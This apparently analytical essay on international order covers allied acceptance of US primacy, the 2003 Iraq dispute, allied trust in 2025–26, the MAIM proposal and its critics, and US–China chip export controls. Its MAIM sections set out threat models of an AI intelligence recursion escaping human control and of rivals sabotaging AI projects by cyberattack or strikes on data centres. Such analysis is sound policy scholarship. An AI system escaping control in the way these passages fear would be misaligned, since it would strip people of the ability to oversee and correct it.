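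Many realists think the allies accepted American primacy mostly because the Soviet Union was the greater danger. Walt's balance-of-threat theory explains their choice and Iran's in 1946 in the same way. On this view, the allies would have accepted American leadership even with far fewer joint committees.

Ikenberry replies that the logic of the system of mutual commitments predated the Cold War and was at least partly independent of it. The Allies designed the economic institutions while the Soviet Union was still fighting on their side, which supports his claim. NATO's timing does not, because its treaty was signed after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. He concedes that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the institutions achieved, and he treats the years after it as a better test.

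NATO survived the Soviet collapse and then took in new members, which counts against the purely threat-based explanation. But the three other explanations all predict that it would survive.

| Why allies accepted American primacy | Expected after the Soviet collapse | Expected if Washington drops its restraint |
|---|---|---|
| They needed protection from the Soviet Union | The alliance weakens | Little changes while they need protection from someone |
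| Institutions limited American power | The alliance lasts | Allies lose trust and hedge |
| American intentions seemed benign | The alliance lasts | Allies lose trust, even if the institutions survive |
| The gap was too wide to contest | The alliance lasts | Allies complain but stay until the gap narrows |

Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions can bind a great power. In the passages that Nau quotes, he argues that an institution is either a tool of the strongest state, and so restrains only the others, or independent of that state and unable to restrain it. He thinks the allies stayed with the United States after the Cold War because they trusted a country "with little history of imperialism or greedy expansion". Filipinos and Mexicans might dispute that description. But in his explanation, the leader's identity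 still matters, and institutions result from trust rather than create it.

Jervis agrees that institutions seldom stop a determined great power at the moment of decision. He thinks they work earlier, by changing officials' habits, creating groups with an interest in cooperation, and shaping which tools a government has when a crisis comes. Schweller finds this hard to disprove and suggests a test. If Jervis is right, states should break with their institutions less often over time, even as the leading state declines.

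In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American predominance would be durable and peaceful. He thought the United States was too powerful for a coalition against it to work. Geography also helped, because any state in Europe or Asia that armed heavily would frighten its neighbours before it frightened Americans. He thought the main danger was that the United States would not stay involved abroad.

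A hopeless imbalance of power explains why governments acquiesced in American primacy and did not organise a coalition against Washington. Ikenberry describes acceptance, and argues that cooperation among the industrial democracies expanded in some areas after the Cold War. The imbalance does not explain why governments chose to work more closely with Washington. His argument works well for Western Europe, but is weaker for Poland and the other eastern countries that joined NATO, whose main reason for joining was fear of Russia.

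### The same institutions seen from Moscow

All this evidence concerns states inside the American system. Glaser (2019) criticises the idea of a liberal international order as "inward looking" because it deals with relations among members and neglects relations with outsiders, including the rivals that might feel threatened.

The Soviet Union could have joined some of the institutions the United States led after the war. It sent a delegation to Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreements. In the summer of 1947 Molotov went to Paris to discuss the Marshall Plan and walked out, and Moscow then made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse to take part. The Soviet Union founded Comecon, an economic organisation for its allies, in 1949, and the Warsaw Pact in 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have tightened his control of Eastern Europe anyway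 or did so partly in response to the Marshall Plan.

The American offers had drawbacks for Moscow that they did not have for London. The International Monetary Fund required members to report their gold holdings, which the Soviet government kept secret. Joining the recovery programme meant sharing economic data and letting Eastern Europe trade more with the West. These demands were milder versions of the Baruch Plan's inspections, which Stalin had refused a few months before the programme was proposed.

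The United States was also unwilling to give its main rival a real voice in NATO, the institution that mattered most. In March 1954, a year after Stalin's death, the Soviet government suggested that it might join. Western governments took this as an attempt to wreck the alliance and refused. They may have been right, but their refusal points to a limit on binding. A voice that could restrain the leader would also let a rival obstruct it, so the leader has good reason to offer such a voice only to states it already trusts.

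The earlier formula helps to show why the same treaty can reassure a member and alarm an outsider. NATO lowered Belgium's estimate, p, of the chance that the United States would use its power against it. The treaty had no obvious effect on the Soviet Union's p, but it added the members' strength to American strength. Suppose a pact leaves a rival's p at 0.5 but raises q, the chance of a decisive advantage, from 0.3 to 0.4, and raises the loss the rival would suffer by attacking from 4 to 12. The rival's expected loss from doing nothing rises from 15 to 20, so it has more to fear. Attacking would reduce that expected loss by 8 but bring a separate loss of 12, so the rival holds back, whereas without the pact it would have attacked.

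German unification is the best case for the view that binding a state through institutions can reassure its rivals as well as its allies. Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO with little resistance partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit them. The American secretary of state, James Baker, made a similar argument to Mikhail Gorbachev in February 1990, when he asked whether Gorbachev would prefer an independent Germany without American troops to one tied to NATO. A rival may well accept an institution that restrains a member it fears. Although Moscow had seen the Multilateral Force as a way to strengthen Germany, it could see NATO in 1990 as a way to contain Germany.

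But the Soviet economy was failing in 1990, and Bonn offered billions of marks to help pay for the troops' withdrawal, so the Soviet government had few alternatives. Even Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand, whose countries belonged to the same institutions as West Germany, opposed unification, as Jervis points out. And when Russia recovered, its objections to NATO's expansion grew stronger, which fits a state that had only acquiesced in the Western order better than one that had accepted it.

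Jervis finds a subtler effect on Moscow. In December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet party's chief ideologist, argued against sending troops into Poland because it would undo years of work for peace, including Leonid Brezhnev's visit to West Germany. Soviet leaders had other reasons to stay out, so his remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that dealings with the other side can make aggression more awkward even when no institution binds the leading power.

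Ikenberry's theory gives limited reason to expect a deal between a democratic leader and an authoritarian rival. In his account, the leader limits its power in exchange for commitments that will still hold when it is weaker. If the rival's government can drop a commitment as easily as Tsar Alexander could, the leader gets little in return and has less reason to offer anything. Nau reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks that states feel less threatened when they share standards for the legitimate use of force, and that institutions mostly follow from this. Schweller objects that a state has as many identities as it has observers. Nau's and Schweller's views are compatible here, because West Germans and Russians saw the same United States differently.

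The peace among the industrial democracies is good evidence that states can live comfortably with a much stronger one, and some evidence that the stronger state's institutions helped. It does not show that those institutions would have the same effect on a state the leader regards as its main opponent.

### Iraq in 2003 and the debate over soft balancing

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after France, Germany and Russia had opposed a Security Council resolution to authorise the war. Some scholars saw this opposition as the start of resistance to American power itself. They called it soft balancing, in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to hinder a dominant power without arming or allying against it. The political scientist Robert Pape warned that if the Bush administration kept using force on its own, other states could turn to hard balancing,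 with weapons and alliances.

Brooks and Wohlforth thought that this confused an ordinary quarrel with a reaction to power. An action counts as soft balancing, in their view, only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They looked at four other possible motives, which were economic interest, regional security, disagreement over the particular policy, and domestic politics, and they found that these explained the opposition to the war better:

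- In Germany, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was trailing before the 2002 election and needed left-wing voters. He refused to support a war even if the Security Council approved one, and he never spoke of balancing the United States.
- Turkey's government backed a deal to let American troops attack from its territory. More members of parliament voted for it than against, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short.
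- Russia had oil contracts and debts at stake in Baghdad. President Putin came out against the war once France and Germany had agreed to lead, and he kept cooperating with Washington on intelligence and arms control.
- French leaders expected a long, bloody occupation that would make terrorism worse.

France is the hardest case for Brooks and Wohlforth, because President Jacques Chirac openly wanted a world with several centres of power. Their criterion is also difficult to apply, since a weaker United States could not have invaded Iraq and there would have been no invasion to oppose. But the military evidence supports them. European leaders sometimes spoke of checking American power while their countries' total defence spending fell. They add that over the previous three decades the United States had spent three times as much on military research and development as all the European Union's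 members combined.

When the United States showed less restraint, its allies refused to help but did not arm against it, and in 2009 France returned to NATO's integrated command. This fits Wohlforth's view that the gap in power was too wide to contest. It also fits the view that strong institutions can survive a bad quarrel, especially since this one was over a single war and the United States had not abandoned its allies.

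North Korea, which Washington counted as an enemy, reacted differently. Its government said in April 2003 that the Iraq war showed the need for a powerful deterrent, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its nuclear programme began long before the war, so the invasion was at most a further reason to continue.

### Allied trust in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration went much further than Bush's. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a founding NATO member. He dropped the tariff threat within days.

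Allied officials said openly that their trust had fallen. After Vice President JD Vance criticised European governments at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, its chairman, Christoph Heusgen, feared that the two sides' shared values were "not that common anymore". If Nau is right that likeness sustains the alliance, this was a more serious worry than any dispute over money. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that the old order had ruptured. The public was also doubtful. In a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34 per cent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, though people who distrust one president may still trust the country.

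Governments mostly responded by hedging. Germany amended its constitution in March 2025 to allow more borrowing for defence, and its next chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had said he wanted Europe to become independent of the United States step by step. France offered to discuss protecting other European countries with its nuclear weapons. That June, NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Trump had demanded this figure, so the spending can help allies keep American support while also preparing Europe to manage without it.

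Most of this rearmament was a response to Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and to the possibility that American protection would end. This fits Mearsheimer's argument, cited by Brooks and Wohlforth, that America's allies were becoming more independent because they feared Washington would prove unreliable in a crisis. By contrast, the European countries that sent a few soldiers to Greenland in January 2026 were reacting to pressure from the United States. Few people would have expected NATO members to do this. Allies again had both of the fears Ikenberry described, abandonment and domination.

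His published view was more confident before these events. Ikenberry (2019) described the first Trump administration as a radical assault on the postwar order and considered how his theory stood up to it. Ikenberry (2022), in *Why American Power Endures*, still held that the American-led order was not in decline. What followed is compatible with his theory that a leader which works through institutions will stay powerful for longer, because the theory doesn't require that a leader restrain itself. Testing it will take many years.

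The theory has trouble explaining how easily the United States left some of the postwar institutions. After so many decades they should have become harder to leave, and by Schweller's test, states should break with them less often. Strictly, his test applies only when the leading state is in clear decline, which the United States may not be. Even so, a president could end dozens of memberships by signing an order. Withdrawal was easiest where few American soldiers, companies or voters depended on the institution. NATO was better protected because in December 2023 Congress had forbidden any president to leave it without the approval of the Senate or an act of Congress.

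That law cannot make a president defend an ally, and an ally that doubts he would has already lost much of what the treaty was meant to provide. As with the treaty, a rival judging an American promise about AI would have to examine who could cancel it, how quickly, and whose support they would need. Denmark could appeal to other members of its alliance and to sympathetic senators. China has no comparable allies in Washington, so it would have to rely much more on the terms of the promise.

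## The proposal to deter any AI leader by threat of sabotage

Rivals that cannot rely on a leader's promises might try to restrain it with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, described an arrangement in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each is ready to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

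### Why rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance

The argument starts from what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a state could fit a decade of AI development into a year, and its lead might become a lasting monopoly on power.

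A rival watching this would fear that the leader might control its AI and dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone, the leader included. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control. The rival does not have to work out which will happen, because either outcome threatens its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a great power would disable the project before it was finished.

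Proponents also think a rival could sabotage the leader's AI projects. It could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI, although proponents expect cyberattacks to make bombing unnecessary. Building the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building them normally and might cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

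Once governments understand this, they should be deterred, since a state gains little from starting a project that others will wreck. Debs and Monteiro's account of nuclear programmes uses the same reasoning, and it predicts trouble when rivals cannot see the investment.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, rivals threaten to act before the leader has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore does not need some of the conditions nuclear deterrence needs. For example, a state need not be able to survive an attack and strike back, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out.

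### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in a state of MAIM, but that it could collapse into war without deliberate upkeep. They want governments to tell each other in advance which steps they might take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, because a state that made its project invulnerable would seem to be preparing to dominate. This agreement is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

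The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections. Rivals would be less likely to attack a government's data centres if it could show that they served only ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch, and suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying, so that no human inspector learned the owner's secrets. AI inspectors might reduce the problem that arose in 1946, when inspections would have helped American planners find Soviet targets, but nobody has yet shown that a government would trust them.

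### Whether the argument exempts anyone

Hendrycks and Khoja treat every national bid alike. They write that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. In terms of the earlier threshold example, they assume the possible loss is so large that even a fairly trusted leader is too dangerous.

Russia is an easy case for Hendrycks and Khoja, because it would distrust the United States anyway. Britain or Japan would be a better test of their argument. They say that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, but their reason is that the leader might lose control of it. A worried ally can also take milder steps than sabotage, as Washington did when it blocked computer sales to France.

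The leader's identity matters to the argument in one respect. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes and extremist groups because deterrence works only on governments that weigh the consequences of their actions. On this view, a leader's character affects whether others can deter it but has little to do with whether they would accept its dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not clearly exempt a multilateral project from the threat of sabotage. It lists an international consortium, a "CERN for AI" named after the physics laboratory that many European governments share, as a less-cited version of the monopoly strategy. It compares the consortium to the Baruch Plan, which a table places among the high-control options the paper rejects. Yet all its specific criticism of a monopoly concerns an American project. Its conclusion raises the possibility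 that, after a period of growth and better relations, states could together supervise a slow recursion, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

So the proposal seems to allow joint development only if the main rivals oversee it, and only after the standoff has eased. A consortium that left out China would still be vulnerable, because the proposal predicts sabotage if any capable rival finds a project too risky. Even a neutral joint body could be attacked. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the rival also saw a 10 per cent chance that the joint body would lose control of its AI, which would also mean a loss of 100. Attacking would then reduce the rival's expected loss by 5.2 instead of 1.2, which is more than the attack's cost of 4. If greater caution cut that chance to 5 per cent, attacking would reduce the expected loss by only 3.2, and the rival would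 not attack.

### The lack of a visible moment to act

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could not see a rival's progress well enough to know when to intervene. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than competing American models. Development is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it.

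A government could therefore sabotage a harmless project, such as a Chinese chip stockpile meant for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a new kind of model until it was too late to act. Better spying would reduce both errors, but it could also help the spying state copy what it found and speed up its own programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a threshold, the moment when a large fleet of AI systems begins designing its successors on its own. David Abecassis, another critic, had objected that this process might take only days or weeks, but they answer that most projections give it months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't specified how devastating the attack would have to be,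 yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is a poor comparison because everybody would notice a national blackout, while the start of a recursion might be hard to notice even inside the company. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a recursion may already have begun, since AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. If people hand over research to AI systems gradually, governments could disagree for months about whether anyone had crossed the line.

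A government with poor evidence would rely on its opinion of the other side, as with nuclear programmes, so MAIM might work differently against different leaders even though its logic is the same for all of them.

### Constant mutual suspicion

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, objected that MAIM could itself cause a crisis. They feared that two governments that had each promised to attack under unclear conditions would watch each other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this might escalate. One side expects to be attacked if it seems close to success, so it strikes first, and the other, knowing this, tries to strike even sooner.

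Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals or stealing their models. Agreed steps and inspections would at least give frightened governments an alternative to war.

The reply works if governments already expect a sudden and decisive lead. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr disputes that they do. He finds no sign that either the American or the Chinese government fears sudden defeat. American officials assume they will stay ahead, and most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in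 different fields, and that factories and laboratories will need years to turn it into usable power.

If he is right, publicly adopting MAIM could spread the fear it is meant to manage. But he admits that governments could act on a belief in sudden dominance even if that belief were false. Agreed limits on sabotage might help in that case, though governments would probably find them hardest to negotiate then.

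### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it gave the project up or carried on and was sabotaged, so it may as well try. If sabotage often failed, carrying on would be the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state racing under threat would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would take money from research, and that its refusal to negotiate would persuade others that it was dangerous. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it only slowed a determined state or pushed it towards less risky methods.

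More severe threats would deter better, but governments would be less likely to believe them. A state has more reason to stop if it fears strikes on its territory than if it fears only a delay. But Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to vulnerabilities that would take fewer attacks to exploit, including the fragile supply of advanced chips. But a blockade of chips would harm many countries besides the leader and could itself start a war. Mazarr also notes that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone stopped it could presumably defend itself from then on.

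Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines. Stuxnet is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging because Iran kept enriching and 15 years later was close to weapons-grade material. However, Stuxnet was secret and no one had threatened it in advance, so it shows more about how much sabotage can delay a programme than about whether the prospect of sabotage would prevent one.

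Some critics would make AI programmes and societies harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to withstand whatever AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr combines a similar policy with mutual restraint and would disperse, conceal and defend AI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortifying data centres dangerous because it suggests a bid for dominance. The disagreement is partly about how rivals perceive the state taking these measures, since a rival could see the same hidden facility as prudence in a state it trusted and as preparation for conquest in one it feared.

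### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND studied the likelihood of war directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identified variables that affect the pressure to attack, applied them to three scenarios involving AGI, and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the published version in his newsletter, Import AI (2025). An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for the first mover. These beliefs all concern the size, speed and permanence of the shift in power. In the bargaining theory that Burdette and Demelash draw on, the leading AI actor's perceived intentions would matter because they change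 how much harm others expect from that shift.

Such a war is improbable partly because a government would have to hold several demanding beliefs at once. It would also have to fight a nuclear power that seemed to be doing nothing hostile. Rendall and colleagues cite the study for this second point. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues described six ways in which AI could contribute to a war, including shifts in the balance of power. According to a RAND newsletter, they judged that AI probably would not cause a war.

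Burdette and Demelash also found that a preventive attack was more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows whether it works and may have better means of attack. In the 1940s, too, the Americans who talked of preventive war wanted to preserve a nuclear monopoly. When the leader is the one deciding whether to attack, its view of its rivals matters more than their view of it. Washington treated the French and Chinese nuclear programmes differently, which suggests that it might tolerate a British AGI more easily than a Chinese one.

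Katzke and Futerman put the danger much higher. They think a rival might choose a limited cyber or conventional attack because it expected the United States to avoid escalating to nuclear war. Better secrecy would not necessarily help the leader. If spies could steal its research, rivals would keep up and the leader would gain little from racing. If spies could not, rivals might see an attack as their only remaining option.

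These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage and that governments know it, whereas Burdette and Demelash also consider how likely those conditions are. Suppose a government had a 10 per cent chance of becoming convinced of this advantage, and a 50 per cent chance of attacking if it was. The overall probability of an attack would be only 5 per cent, even though the risk from a convinced government would be high.

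Governments' beliefs could therefore decide the outcome. Clark describes a resulting dilemma, in which explaining AI's possible power to policymakers might make war more likely, but keeping them uninformed seems wrong and could leave them unprepared. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says China could probably follow American progress. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

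Rendall and colleagues take a position between the two. They find an attack hard to imagine now but much more likely during a visible intelligence explosion. They also describe ways that war could start without a deliberate attack on an AI programme. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. An AI race could also raise the risk of war in a confrontation over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

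### When rivals would treat leaders differently

The accounts imply different answers to the question of whether it would matter who was ahead.

| Account | Chance of an attack | What could make rivals treat two leaders differently |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High if a state bids for dominance | Whether rivals supervise the project, and how cautiously it proceeds |
| Mazarr | Low if progress is gradual, higher if states threaten sabotage | Whether the leader has shown restraint with earlier AI capabilities |
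| Burdette and Demelash | Low | How much harm they expect from the shift in power |
| Katzke and Futerman | Substantial if rivals understand the stakes and expect to lose | Whether they are allies, and whether they think the leader would hold back |
| Rendall and colleagues | Doubtful now, much higher during a visible intelligence explosion | Existing disputes, and how visible the leader's progress is |

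The leader's identity matters least in Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because a friendly government can lose control of its AI as easily as a hostile one. A rival could still think one country's engineers and regulators are more careful than another's, but that judgment is about competence and could favour a leader whose political system the rival dislikes.

In Katzke and Futerman's model, a rival's identity matters more than their warnings about war suggest. They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were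 worth only 3, it would need to see more than an even chance. A state's beliefs about the other government could then decide the outcome. It might hold back when facing Britain but race when facing China.

Trust can prevent sabotage only if each side does best by answering restraint with restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study of the contest between the United States and China, models a single round in which the two sabotage each other, although both would do better by cooperating. Root finds that shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Trust could then matter, and so could inspections, which would help most between governments that have little reason to believe each other.

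## How Washington and Beijing treat each other's AI progress

The United States already takes preventive action short of force to slow China's AI development, mainly by denying it advanced chips. China has responded with economic restrictions of its own, and in 2026 the two governments began to discuss shared dangers. Neither has yet faced a lead that looked decisive, so their behaviour shows how rivals treat an ordinary lead.

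### From the 2022 controls to the three-tier rule

According to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, the American rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and some items for making chips. In a later notice, the bureau said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules of December 2024 went further, aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*. In 1964, the State Department thought that bombing China's nuclear sites would also delay its progress by a few years, but at the risk of war.

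In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted other countries into three groups. About 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. All others, including friendly states such as Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced national limits of roughly 50,000 chips over three years unless buyers met special conditions.

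In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The problem went beyond access to chips. Governments that had considered themselves friends of the United States could now see from an official list that it did not fully trust them.

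### Who gets the same chip in late 2026

The controls applied to shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Pressure to close this gap grew in the autumn over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies sending any to China.

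On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to AI chips, based mainly on where a customer has its headquarters. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed, because a data centre that starts serving such customers needs permission for the new use, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

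Separately, sellers need licences to ship to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The table shows how the rules apply to different buyers of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

| Who wants the chip | What the rules require | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A British company, for a data centre in Britain | No licence, unless Chinese companies would use too much of the computing power | No special risk |
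| An American company, for a data centre in Malaysia | No licence, but reports to Washington | Exempt because of its headquarters |
| A Malaysian company, for a data centre next door | A licence, decided case by case | "Higher-than-normal risk of diversion" |
| A data centre in any country that would rent a large amount to a Chinese company | A licence | Renting would get round the limits on shipments |
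| A company in China | Not for sale, though the H200 is available under licence | Military advantage and keeping the American lead |

The two Malaysian data centres would have the same chips and the same power, so their treatment depends on who owns them. Washington fears China's use of Malaysian computers rather than Malaysia itself, much as Moscow judged NATO's Multilateral Force by West Germany's part in it. Countries friendly to the United States can also come under suspicion. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers based in Taiwan can qualify for easier treatment at factories abroad, while Israeli designers cannot unless they already have approval. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the buyers are on an approved list.

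The rule uses an embargo list of 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The countries are listed because of their relations with the United States, and most have no significant AI industry to slow. China is the only one that could plausibly catch up, and the rule was plainly aimed at it. This suggests that Washington chooses which countries to restrict based on their identity, and how much effort to put into enforcement based on their power.

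No ally is close to overtaking the United States in AI, so there is no direct evidence of how Washington would respond if Britain or Japan were about to do so. Washington denied computers to France in the 1960s, which suggests that an ally might face restrictions too.

### Security or commercial advantage

China's government offers another explanation. Rediff's *Ahead of Trump visit, China slams US curbs on chips* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the November rule "economic coercion" meant to target China's high-tech industry. On this view, the United States would treat any serious commercial competitor the same way.

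The exemption for American companies is weak evidence that commercial interests shape American chip controls. A Japanese company building a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence that an American one does not, though Japan is unlikely to pass chips to China. There is a security reason for the exemption, since Washington can inspect and punish American companies more easily, but the exemption also helps those companies sell cloud computing in a growing market. The sale of H200 chips to China is also easier to explain as business than as an attempt to hold China back.

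Other facts about the rule fit the commercial explanation badly. Nvidia, which has the most to lose from the rule, had lobbied against it. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or videos, but not those that generate new content. Online shops and video platforms rely on recommendations to make money, so a government trying to cripple Chinese commerce would be unlikely to exempt recommendation systems. However, the exemption does benefit the data centres that rent to these companies.

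Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, combines the two motives. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a government sees its lead as a defence, almost anything that helps its companies stay ahead counts as security. A rival would struggle to tell that government from one that only wanted the profits.

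### China's economic denial

China first banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for American chip controls. Chipmakers, satellite builders and arms manufacturers use these minerals, and China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets. It widened those controls in October.

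China's retaliation worked better than retaliation usually does. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China suspended several of its measures for a year. Senior Chinese officials who met an American delegation shortly afterwards were highly satisfied. *Dispatch from Beijing* (2025), the Atlantic Council's account of that visit, concludes that Chinese leaders believed rare earths had given them parity with Washington and would not readily give up that leverage.

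In November 2026 the United States issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors, which tested whether China would use its minerals ban again. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry's statement, published in full in Chinese in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), ends by threatening countermeasures if the United States persists. A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a scholar at a trade research academy, presented the extension as goodwill in the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

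The extension left China with considerable leverage, since the ban on exports to American military users and the general licensing system both stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the two months roughly matched the time left in the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January. China had therefore put off the decision until it could see what else Washington would do.

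China's restrictions on mineral exports are not only a response to chip controls. The April 2025 measures responded to tariffs, and the Atlantic Council's account suggests that the October 2025 measures had long been planned. China would still have reasons to keep control of its minerals even if the United States gave up its AI lead.

### Self-reliance in chips

Beijing's other response is to try to end its dependence on American chips. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators broadly agree more controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China had also just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and it wants to found a world AI organisation.

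Companies that need computing power now do not always share the government's patience. In November, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the American rule arrived. Yet Bessent said China had placed a "paucity of orders" even for the H200, because it was building its own chips. He thinks those chips are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so.

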